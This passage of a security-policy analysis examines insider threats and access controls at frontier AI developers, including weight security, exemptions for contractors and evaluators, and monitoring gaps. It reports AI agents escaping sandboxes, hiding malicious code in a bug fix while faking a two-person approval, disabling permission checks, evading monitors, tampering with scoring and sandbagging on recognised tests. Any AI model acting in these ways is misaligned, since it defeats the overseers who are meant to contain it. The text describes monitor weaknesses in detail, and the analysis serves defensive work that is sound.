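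### RAND's security levels and the developers' claims

RAND, an American research institute, published the usual scale for comparing these protections in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of the scale's five levels describes a kind of attacker, and a developer reaches a level if it can probably stop that kind of attacker from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker the developer should withstand |
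|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND first lists insiders as a threat at SL3. Each level builds on the ones below it, so a developer at SL4 or SL5 must also defend against insiders, who at those levels may be working for a foreign state. RAND's near-term advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and setting up an insider-threat programme. For the highest levels, it adds physical limits on bandwidth and completely isolated networks. These measures matter more against more capable attackers, because a state that has recruited one employee may also be able to break into the laptop of the colleague who must approve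 that employee's requests.

Even SL4 may be too low for the most valuable models. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a LessWrong post about the work AI safety will require, pointed out that SL4 would withstand routine attacks by states but not attacks that a state makes a top priority. The commenter thought this was not enough for models that could substantially speed up AI research, since states would badly want to steal them.

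Developers' public statements are hard to place on this scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, basic insiders and untargeted attacks by states. That looks like SL3 for outsiders but less than SL3 for insiders. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a design much like Anthropic's, in which access to weight storage requires approval from more than one party and expires, and outbound traffic can go only to listed destinations. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended SL2 for models that give significant help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

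However, a recommended level is only a target, and a design may have exceptions. OpenAI's description and this version of Google DeepMind's framework predate the models that now pass the hardest cyber tests. The recommended SL2 looks much too low for a model with serious cyber capability, now that such a model can break into a hardened network for $168.

### The dispute over ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 standard promised to protect against, then launched Claude Opus 4 under the standard later that month. Anthropic's version history shows that the standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

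Under the amendment, anyone who can request access to systems that process weights counts as a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 does not require protection against the people who file requests under the two-party control. The control still helps against threats within the standard's scope, since a criminal who takes over one engineer's account also needs a second person's approval. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that a company could be "highly protected" from organised criminals if the exception covered much of its technical staff, because criminals typically break in through a hacked insider's access. If the company has few defences against a dishonest engineer, it will also have few against a hacker using that engineer's account.

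The LessWrong discussion began in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, posted an argument that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He was concerned about people at the cloud providers that host Anthropic's models. Habryka noted that the policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have such teams. With a senior executive's support, a team like that could enter its own company's data centre, alter the access records and work on the machines undisturbed. Protecting the contents of a machine's memory from someone with unlimited physical access is very hard. Anthropic had published a paper on what this would take, and Habryka thought most data centres did not yet meet the paper's recommendations.

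Habryka didn't think an attack was likely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three providers had a capable team, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. One critic replied that an attack would be a felony and that Microsoft had far more to lose than to gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's executives also had a lot to lose when the company cheated on emissions tests. More importantly, he argued, Anthropic had promised to withstand certain kinds of attackers and had made no exception for those with little motive.

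Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for any provider. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka later reported a second, brief reply in which Clinton said the 14 May amendment dealt with the concern. The second reply is somewhat at odds with the first, because it relies on certain people in the cloud being outside the scope of protections that Clinton had said applied there.

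Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, defended the exclusion at more length. He thought it natural to count people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders. His main worry about models of that generation was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. Habryka objected that "insiders" normally means a company's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading could exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights.

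Karnofsky then conceded that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he did not know why the policy instead referred to access to systems that process them. On his reading, a data-centre employee who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights is within the standard's scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

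Another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, whatever their level of privilege, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is good evidence that a data-centre manager could not log in and copy the weights. It is weaker evidence that a team could not get them by taking a machine apart, and it covers only one provider. Habryka suspected, without much confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's.

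Anthropic requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. Outsiders can't check whether the hosts comply. Habryka was right that the policy's wording did not clearly exempt cloud staff. It remains unsettled whether those staff could have taken the weights.

### Insiders in the current policy, up to the chief executive

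Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, places its strictest demands about insiders among the recommendations for the industry. It recommends that developers show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would likely require an internal usage policy and controls that prevent anyone from getting around it, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Developers would also have to address internal tools with weaker restrictions and the possibility that someone secretly modifies a model.

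The industry recommendations are far broader than ASL-3, which protects weights from theft. They would cover every route to a dangerous capability and everyone who might take one. But Anthropic states that it can't commit to them unilaterally. It promises to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections, but that promise doesn't extend them to sophisticated insiders. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the new attention to insiders but called the whole document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The criticism is fair here, since controls on the chief executive are only recommended.

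The recommendation also takes effect late, only once AI can replace a developer's whole research staff at competitive cost or doubles the pace of AI progress. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, although an insider could already use an unrestricted model to launch a seriously damaging one.

A company would find it hard to control its chief executive even if it intended to. An engineer who struggles to refuse a manager will find it harder still to refuse the person who runs the company. The executive could also order an administrator to change the list of approvers. An effective control would need a second approver whom the executive can't dismiss, perhaps someone who answers to the board, and administrators with the right to refuse orders to bypass the control. Version 3.4 does not cover such details.

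Anthropic's plan relies more on watching insiders. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. These records could reveal an engineer's misuse of properly approved access, and an executive's too if the people who read the results are free to report it.

### The 2026 hardening effort

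Anthropic's largest practical changes began in April 2026, when its security team started the drive described in the previous section. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale the old access controls were not designed for.

One of the two changes that directly affect someone trying to steal weights was the cut in accounts with standing access. Anthropic published no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed most of these accounts or only a few. Automated accounts deserve as much attention as human ones, because an engineer who controls a program with standing access can use that access without asking anyone for approval.

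The other change was to block all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Data can then leave only for destinations that somebody has allowed, whereas a speed limit lets it go anywhere slowly. An insider can't send the weights to a server at home, so they would look for an allowed destination that they can also use privately, such as a large cloud storage service where the company's account and the thief's may share an address. A careful administrator therefore restricts traffic to particular accounts as well as particular addresses, and has a second person review additions to the list.

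Anthropic also retired old infrastructure and shared services, tightened the isolated environments its programs run in, and expanded monitoring of individual machines. Old systems are a common way around newer controls because they may never have been connected to the approval system.

Complete isolation is still some way off. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would slow its staff, but had postponed the accompanying physical controls. It now plans to move some serving systems into isolated environments soon. Serving may be the easiest work to isolate because only prompts and responses need to cross the boundary, whereas researchers constantly move code, data and checkpoints in and out.

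In its wider hardening programme, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Models that require the strictest insider controls under its own policy could therefore arrive months before the target date.

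## Granting staff access to models with safeguards removed

Controls on the weights do little about an insider who is allowed to query a model with reduced safeguards, because that person can leave with what they learned from its answers without taking the weights. Isolating the servers doesn't help much either, because the developer still has to let prompts and answers through. A developer therefore needs separate controls on who may use these models, for what purpose and for how long.

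### Listing the models and ranking them

A developer can't restrict access to a model it has lost track of, so the controls start with an inventory. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that builds on the guide by Delaney and colleagues, proposes listing every model in internal use, including altered copies of public ones. The inventory should include helpful-only models and the permissive models that a developer makes for defenders. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Cyber extra training in security work and fewer restrictions, whereas it made GPT-5.5 Cyber more permissive without intending to make it much more capable. Developers also train some models to be as dangerous as possible, for example on biological data, to learn how much dangerous capability an outsider could elicit from a model after release.

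Researchers train other models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic described a large model trained on 80 flawed practice tasks in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations the model attacked the systems around it, and it would tamper with its own scoring and give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Other models never leave the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which staff use heavily, according to SiliconANGLE.

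A list of model names is not detailed enough, because the same weights can run with different safeguards, as they do in Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Attack Surface AI notes that the inventory Anthropic published in February 2026 groups models by name, so an altered copy of Opus 4.6 apparently appears only as Opus 4.6.

The developer can then sort the entries into access tiers. In a hypothetical four-tier scheme, any employee may use tier 1 models, which have the same safeguards as the public versions. Tier 2 models are open to named teams, and the company logs their use. To use a tier 3 model, a person needs a grant for a particular project, approved by someone outside that project. Tier 4 adds approval for each session and a live monitor that can stop the session.

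| Kind of model | What an insider could get from it | Starting tier |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only, safeguards on | Stronger help than the public model gives, if they can defeat the safeguards | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned, simulated tools only | Little direct help | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned, real tools | An agent that ignores its limits | 4 |
| Cyber-permissive | Working attack tools | 3, or 4 for the strongest |
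| Helpful-only | Answers on any dangerous subject | 3, or 4 for the strongest |
| Trained for dangerous ability | The most expert help the company can produce | 4 |

The developer should adjust these starting points. A helpful-only version of a three-year-old model may be less useful to an attacker than today's public models, and moving it down a tier lets approvers focus on requests that matter. Attack Surface AI proposes that assessors consider what a model can do, which internal systems it can reach, how it differs from the original, and what could happen if someone stole it, tampered with it or let it act against the company.

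Such an assessment can miss small research copies because nobody intends to release them. Attack Surface AI proposes an automated check of every internal model to determine which ones need full testing. A cautious default would also help. For example, a copy could move up a tier whenever someone removes a safeguard and stay there until an assessor agrees to move it down. In February, Anthropic gave altered copies the same protection level as the model they came from. That level is reasonable for a copy that still refuses harmful requests, but probably too low for one that doesn't.

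### Whether internal models need stronger security

Attack Surface AI recommends that developers secure their riskier internal models to a higher standard than their best public model. It proposes a minimum roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which would withstand routine operations by the most capable states. It estimates that frontier companies are at about SL3 today. Internal models include the most capable and least restricted models, and they are the hardest for outsiders to examine. A developer could also test tight security on a few models before extending it to the whole company.

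The argument for extra security on model weights is strongest for models with no public equivalent, such as Model 2 or a model with costly extra training in a dangerous subject, because a thief couldn't get them elsewhere. Extra security achieves less for the weights of a helpful-only copy of a publicly deployed model, because a thief can steal the deployed version from one of many data centres and train the refusals out of it. An insider who can only query models can't do that training, so strict limits on querying the helpful-only copy make sense even where strict limits on access to its weights don't.

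Tighter security slows the people who use the models, and researchers who find a process unbearable will look for ways around it. Attack Surface AI recommends regularly surveying staff about how new controls would affect their work. It warns that proposals that ignore the burden on staff will lead to more inaction.

### What a grant should contain

A request for access should name one person. If a team shares an account or a key (the long password a program uses to reach the model), nobody can tell from the log who asked a question, and removing one member's access means giving everyone else a new password or key.

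The request should also specify the model, the safeguards the person needs turned off, the tools an agent may use, the kinds of questions and the end date, in enough detail that someone could refuse part of it. A cyber tester, for example, does not need the biological classifier turned off. Blocking and logging need separate switches, because the setting behind Anthropic's contractor gap disabled both at once.

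Choosing a second approver is harder here than for access to weights, because the approver should be outside the project but an expert in its subject. A company may employ only a handful of experts in a field such as virology, all on the same team. It can split the job between a subject expert, who reads the test plan, and a security engineer from another team, who checks the technical setup. A small company may have to borrow the expert from an outside institute.

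The work should then take place in an isolated workspace. For someone asking questions, this can be a managed computer that allows no downloads, copying or other network connections. An agent needs a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which systems it can reach. When Anthropic tested its deliberately misaligned model, it went further and had another AI model invent the response to every action, so none of the systems the agent could attack were real.

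Access should expire when the project ends, and the company should renew it only after someone has read what the person has done so far. While access lasts, the system should record every prompt, answer and action in a log that the user can't edit or switch off. The log is itself a hazard, because it collects the dangerous answers a helpful-only model gives to biology questions. Reviewers therefore need the same access tier as the people they are checking, and the company has to count them as insiders too.

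### What a second person can usefully approve

Having a second person approve every prompt would be slow and achieve little. Suppose an evaluator has 400 biology questions and runs each 25 times because a model's answers vary. At three minutes per prompt, approving all 10,000 would take 500 hours. The approver would also have to judge each prompt before seeing the answer, which is where the danger lies. An insider can split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless, and with an agent, a single approved prompt may set off thousands of actions.

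Approving the project takes much less time, because the expert reads the 400 questions only once, in about 20 hours. The expert can then judge whether the work has a sound purpose and whether the questions serve it. Project approval can't stop the evaluator from asking something else later, unless the software runs only the approved list.

Approving a session sets how long it lasts, which tools the model has and which machines it can reach. The approver doesn't need to predict every action, because the sandbox limits what any action can affect. This works well for agents, but it does little to stop a person from getting dangerous information by reading the model's answers on a screen, which requires neither tools nor a network.

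A second person can also approve what leaves the workspace. Most evaluations need only a score, so an automated grader can mark the answers inside the workspace and send out only the scores. Someone still has to read a sample to check the grader, and that person could memorise an answer or photograph the screen. But if software picks the sample, they would see perhaps a hundred answers instead of ten thousand, and they couldn't choose which ones.

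### A biosecurity evaluator

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator wants to find out whether a new model gives more help with dangerous biology than the last one. The evaluator gets access to a helpful-only version for three weeks. An expert from another team approves the evaluator's 400 test questions, and software runs them and returns scores. The evaluator may also ask up to 200 follow-up questions without prior approval to investigate surprising results.

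A dishonest evaluator would hide questions for a private project among the follow-ups. Anthropic expects biological misuse to take months, and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. If this evaluator needs 60 answers and software gives each follow-up a 5% chance of review, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 is reviewed. But a single question may look legitimate. If the reviewer recognises only one in five as suspicious, the chance of catching the evaluator falls to 45%.

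Cumulative review improves on this because someone spends about ten hours reading all 200 follow-ups in order before the grant is renewed. Sixty questions about getting one procedure to work look odd together, even if each would pass alone. The grant's expiry forces this review to happen, with luck before the project is finished, but the evaluator will already have read the answers given so far.

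The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic's expectation concerns non-experts, while biosecurity evaluators are hired for their expertise. An expert may already know how to do most of the work and need help with only one step. Anthropic says it is unsure whether even a non-expert could get a useful plan from a single session. thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one exchange could help a great deal if it removed the one obstacle holding someone back. Against an expert insider, approving the questions in advance and hiding most of the answers probably gives more protection than a three-week limit.

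### A cyber tester

A hypothetical cyber tester wants to know whether the same model can break into a simulated company network, so they start an agent on Friday evening and plan to read the results on Monday. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, typically needed about 15 hours to break into a hard network. A dishonest tester who pointed the agent at a real company could therefore complete the attack by Saturday, and a review three weeks later would be too late to prevent the damage.

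Most of the protection must therefore be in place before the session starts. A second person approves the list of targets and the network rules, and software locks them. An automatic test confirms that the sandbox has no route to the internet. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run this check before every evaluation and to keep the model's access keys outside the sandbox, and it follows the same practices internally. To attack a real company, the tester would have to change the network rules, which would require the second person's approval again.

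Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which targets and actions are allowed. It recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim that the model has no access, because the claim can be false. In July, Claude models that had been told they were offline may have concluded that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Clear instructions reduce this kind of accident, but they don't protect against a malicious tester, who would write different ones.

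Some tests need internet access, and safety then depends much more on the live monitor. In late July the AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with internet access and with the models' cyber safeguards off. rud.is reports that models acted against real targets in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent hid a malicious program inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. It then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved, which would have satisfied a two-person rule that requires two accounts without checking that they belong to different people.

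A monitor can prevent harm only if it acts in time. An alert that reaches a person within half an hour can interrupt a 15-hour intrusion, but it would come too late to stop the deletion of a database, which takes seconds. Anthropic has built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks attempts to escape a sandbox before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human. For a cyber session, this kind of automatic stop is more useful than a thorough review the following week.

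A second person should also approve the results before they leave the workspace. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. Code that exploits such a flaw fits in a small file and could be sold, so it should stay in the workspace, and someone other than the tester should send the maintainers what they need.

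### How Anthropic grants exemptions

The best-documented cases of access with reduced safeguards involve Anthropic's customers. Anthropic manually vets users and exempts some from its real-time biological and chemical classifiers if their work requires it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and that a few hundred users elsewhere had them.

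Until November 2025, Anthropic exempted large organisations as a whole. Since 19 November, it has granted exemptions to individuals within them, and only to employees who can show a need. It still reviews security at the level of the organisation, and it now also checks whether the customer's activities could substantially increase the risk of harm. The change brings the grants closer to least privilege and adds only a modest amount of work. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing 10,000 people would take about 1,700 hours, less than one person's working year. A review that short could confirm someone's job, but would hardly be long enough to examine their project.

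Users of Claude Gov, Anthropic's product for the American government, need Secret or Top Secret clearance and work on isolated networks from approved locations. Anthropic is willing to serve any number of them without requiring classifiers, although millions of people hold such clearances. These users have passed stricter checks than most AI company staff, but the arrangement Anthropic describes does not require a stated project or a second approver, so it relies heavily on the clearance.

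Outsiders also have reason to steal exempted access. Anthropic pays specialist firms to search criminal markets for leaked keys, particularly those from exempted organisations. It has also considered whether an outsider could hijack an exempted agent with instructions hidden in a web page, and thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would get significant help with a biological weapon this way. According to rud.is, one of its reasons is that if hijacking agents were easy, thieves would already be doing it on a large scale for free computing. That offers some reassurance, but a weapons-maker might need only a few dozen answers, far fewer than someone after free computing.

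Anthropic's own threat model supports reviewing a person's questions over time, but in February the company said it had given offline monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. rud.is reports that Anthropic has since started moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect misuse that shows only across many requests. That period would still cover only part of a biological project that lasts for months.

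### Anthropic's controls on its own staff

Anthropic said in August that it was building controls on how its employees run models inside the company, aimed at accidental use of agents with weaker protections. rud.is describes such an accident, in which an employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

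Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. A control against accidents doesn't necessarily stop someone who turns off protections on purpose, and in August Anthropic's monitoring could still be disabled in some simple ways.

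The monitoring also focuses on agents. As of the August risk report, Anthropic checked all extended reasoning from the most common agent software, but only inconsistently sampled other traffic, at a rate of about 0.02%. An insider who asked 60 biology questions in an ordinary chat would have had about a 1% chance of having any of them sampled. thezvi lists what the monitors check for, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging the task or hiding from oversight. A model that gives a dishonest employee exactly what they ask for may do none of these things. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, but that still doesn't cover an insider who asks questions in an ordinary chat.

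Anthropic now reviews a new model before staff can use it widely. It first released Model 2 only to parts of the company with better controls. thezvi welcomed this but noted that the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and relied largely on tests of earlier versions of the model.

### What OpenAI did after the Critical rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, whether or not the company ever releases the model. Attack Surface AI considers this rule an exception among developers' policies but criticises how little OpenAI had specified about the safeguards. It also points out that the rule misses untested models and models that are dangerous but not clearly Critical.

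The rule was first used in practice in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's preliminary finding that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes, tighter network isolation and fewer standing privileges. From 7 August, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Previously, only some of this work was monitored. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses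 about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The rule also slowed OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and at first restricted which staff could use it as a coding agent. It paused any work that didn't comply. Restricting early access had already proved useful with another model. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI stopped internal use of a long-running model after a limited, monitored rollout revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed.

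These controls are substantial, but OpenAI designed most of them for a model that misbehaves on its own. *Path to Astra* says the company must guard against malicious users as well as misaligned models, both during development and before release. The measures it describes against malicious users are mainly protections for a public product, such as refusals, classifiers and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. Encryption and access controls would hinder an insider who wanted the weights, but the main control on an insider with permission to test Astra's hacking ability would be the monitor. It checks for unauthorised actions and might not flag a tester's request for attack code as unusual.

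An insider could also tell the model to help them avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks fewer rules than its predecessor. This is reassuring about agents run by honest employees, but a malicious employee would give the model the same instruction.

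### The charge that internal safeguards are missing

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, criticised the companies' internal practices at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models inside the companies. He thought that running models with cyber safeguards off and with too little adversarial testing might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name one.

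In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for that test. Anthropic similarly admitted that its classifiers and public monitoring had been off during Claude's three break-ins that month.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards work when they are on. It tested the public safeguards it had at the time against the Hugging Face incident and believes they would have prevented it. Anthropic has said that its internal security didn't contribute to its July incidents, which happened in the outside evaluator's misconfigured environment. But it accepted that there was a failure of operational security and that it had largely relied on that configuration as a single layer of defence.

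Chan's description was somewhat out of date by late September, because both companies had added monitoring and isolation over the summer. But OpenAI had just disclosed another sandbox escape and paused training for the second time in three months, so the new controls were not yet reliable.

The companies' explanation for switching safeguards off also justifies removing refusals and classifiers better than it justifies removing monitoring. Testers can't measure what a model can do if the model refuses or a classifier blocks the answer. But a log doesn't block anything, and a monitor that stops an agent only when it leaves the approved targets need not interfere with a legitimate test. Anthropic restarted its cyber evaluations in August with such a monitor running.

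## Contractors, data vendors and outside testers

Many of the people who use a developer's unreleased or less restricted models work for other organizations. Anthropic's human-feedback platforms alone gave access to about 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted. Independent evaluators are far fewer, but they can often do more with a model than most of the developer's employees can.

### Why people outside the payroll have inside access

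Developers use human feedback to train models. Typically, a person compares two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind people prefer. A developer needs a very large number of these comparisons in many languages and subjects, and it may need doctors one month and programmers the next, so it buys the work from data-labelling vendors, which recruit and pay the people who do it.

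Feedback is most useful before a model is finished, so contractors may talk to versions that the public can't use. Some are red-teamers, who try to get harmful answers so that the developer can train the model to refuse. Asking how to grow a pathogen can be part of the job, so a dishonest red-teamer is hard to spot.

The developer can read what a contractor asks the model, which the vendor may not see, but it may know the contractor only as an account number. The vendor knows who the contractor is and when they leave. If nobody tells the developer that a contractor has left, the account keeps working. A developer can limit this by making every account expire after a month unless the vendor confirms that the person still works on the project.

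Responsibility for vetting is harder to divide. A vendor that has promised thousands of workers by next month has little reason to check them thoroughly. The developer can set screening standards in the contract and audit whether the vendor meets them, or keep the most sensitive work for people it has checked itself.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to adjust its safeguards for selected partners after assessing how trustworthy they were and whether their purpose was beneficial. It called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning it would make up for the weaker safeguards. On the human-feedback platforms, the biological safeguards were off and Anthropic had left the vetting to its vendors, so nothing made up for the missing safeguards.

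### The eleven-month classifier gap

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that it had failed to run its biological classifiers on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025, when it first released a model with the classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that people on the platforms had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in that time. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

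This happened because the internal-use setting described earlier disabled both blocking and the recording of flagged messages. Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, but nothing showed reviewers which ones were worth reading.

Anthropic wrote that many of its vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the threat from known chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to novel ones. Anthropic thinks a CB-1 threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, before April 2026.

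Anthropic wrote its previous risk report in February, while the gap was still open. That report included a section on universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions, but a contractor wouldn't have needed to get past the biological classifiers. Similarly, thezvi concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have found a route where they don't run.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

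| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Reported human review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None |
| Known red-teaming exercises | 378 | A random sample of 30 |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and because Anthropic expects weapons work to need sustained help.

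That conclusion is probably right about ordinary contractors, since very few people want to build such a weapon, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who took the job in order to misuse it. Red-teaming would have been that person's best cover, and staff read only a sample of the red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 they read came from the 378 flagged ones, about 35 of the 378 could have been misuse and a random sample would still have had a 5% chance of missing all of them. The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams also matter for insider risk, because a dishonest employee's questions would have been among them, though most or all of the transcripts may have been legitimate tests.

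Short conversations offer only limited reassurance. The average person on the platforms had about 2,700 exchanges over the eleven months, so someone could have spread a long project over many brief conversations. A scan that judges each message or transcript separately could miss it, especially if each question looked harmless. The cumulative review described in the previous section would be more likely to catch it, and could start with people who asked about biology when their assignment didn't call for it.

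In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It has since raised its rating for that time to low, and admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. thezvi is troubled that such mistakes tend to last so long and affect so many people.

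Other developers may have the same problem. Anthropic says it published the failure partly to prompt them to check, but The Next Web found no rival that had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### What a second approval would have changed

The gap began when the classifiers came into use, so the platforms' traffic probably already had the internal-use setting, and the new classifiers ignored any traffic with it. If so, nobody switched the classifiers off for contractors, and a two-person rule for changes to safeguard settings would not have applied.

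A second approval would have been most useful when Anthropic launched the classifiers and exempted internal traffic. The approver could have asked for a list of every system that used the setting and how many people each one served, and would have been unlikely to miss an entry showing some 50,000 outside workers. An approver who saw only "internal use" would probably have agreed, so the rule would have helped only if the request showed whom the exemption affected.

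The decision to stop recording flags should have required its own approval, as an ordinary separation of duties. The approver should preferably have come from the team that reviews the flags, because that team needed them and had a practical reason to object. The classifiers might then still have alerted a reviewer even though they couldn't block anything, and the gap could have ended within days.

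An expiry date on the exemption would have given Anthropic more chances to notice the gap. If the exemption had expired every 90 days, someone would have had to renew it three times before April 2026. If each reviewer had an even chance of spotting the contractors, there would have been a one in eight chance that all three missed them.

An automatic test would have been cheaper and more reliable. Each day, a program could send every platform a harmless message designed to trigger the classifier, and raise an alarm if the message got an answer. This would have revealed the gap on the first day. A count of flags would also have raised suspicion, because the platform produced none for eleven months even though people were paid to seek harmful answers on it.

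These tests work less well against a malicious insider, who could apply the internal-use setting to a private account that the test program doesn't cover. To guard against this, the company needs a second person to approve every new use of the setting, and software that blocks any use without that approval.

### How contractors reached Mythos Preview

The Next Web describes a separate failure on the same platforms, in which a stolen key gave a few contractors access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outsider in April 2026. The flaw was in a data-collection platform, and the route to Anthropic's models had been open for several weeks.

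Anthropic relied on a tip to learn about the access. It then contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, but by then the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for more than 300 hours.

A two-person rule for access requests would not have stopped these contractors, because they never requested access. Least privilege would have helped more. A key for collecting feedback on one model should work only for that model, and only from the platform that needs it. The contractors' key also gave access to other models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. An alert for any use of Mythos Preview from a data-collection platform would have given Anthropic a chance to find the problem on its own.

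Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably weren't making biological weapons and would worry far more about distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful distillation attack if they also bring a real improvement in dangerous skills. A program could collect that many in two weeks at about 700 a day, but nobody has reported that the contractors did this.

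The Next Web and rud.is are clearly describing the event in the August report. They agree on the contractors, the stolen key, the two weeks and the 90-minute response. According to thezvi, the report covers it as a separate incident, immediately before the classifier gap. April press reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview may concern the same event, since the model and the month match, but neither The Next Web nor rud.is makes that connection, so this is unconfirmed.

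### How to give outside testers deep access

Independent evaluators need deeper access than most contractors because a shallow test can give the wrong result. A model may refuse a task it could do, or behave well because it recognises the test. thezvi describes an Anthropic experiment with a copy of Opus 4.8 that had learned to cheat for rewards. The copy cheated much less when researchers presented a task as a test for cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back for that reason. A tester who saw only its final answers could have mistaken it for an honest model.

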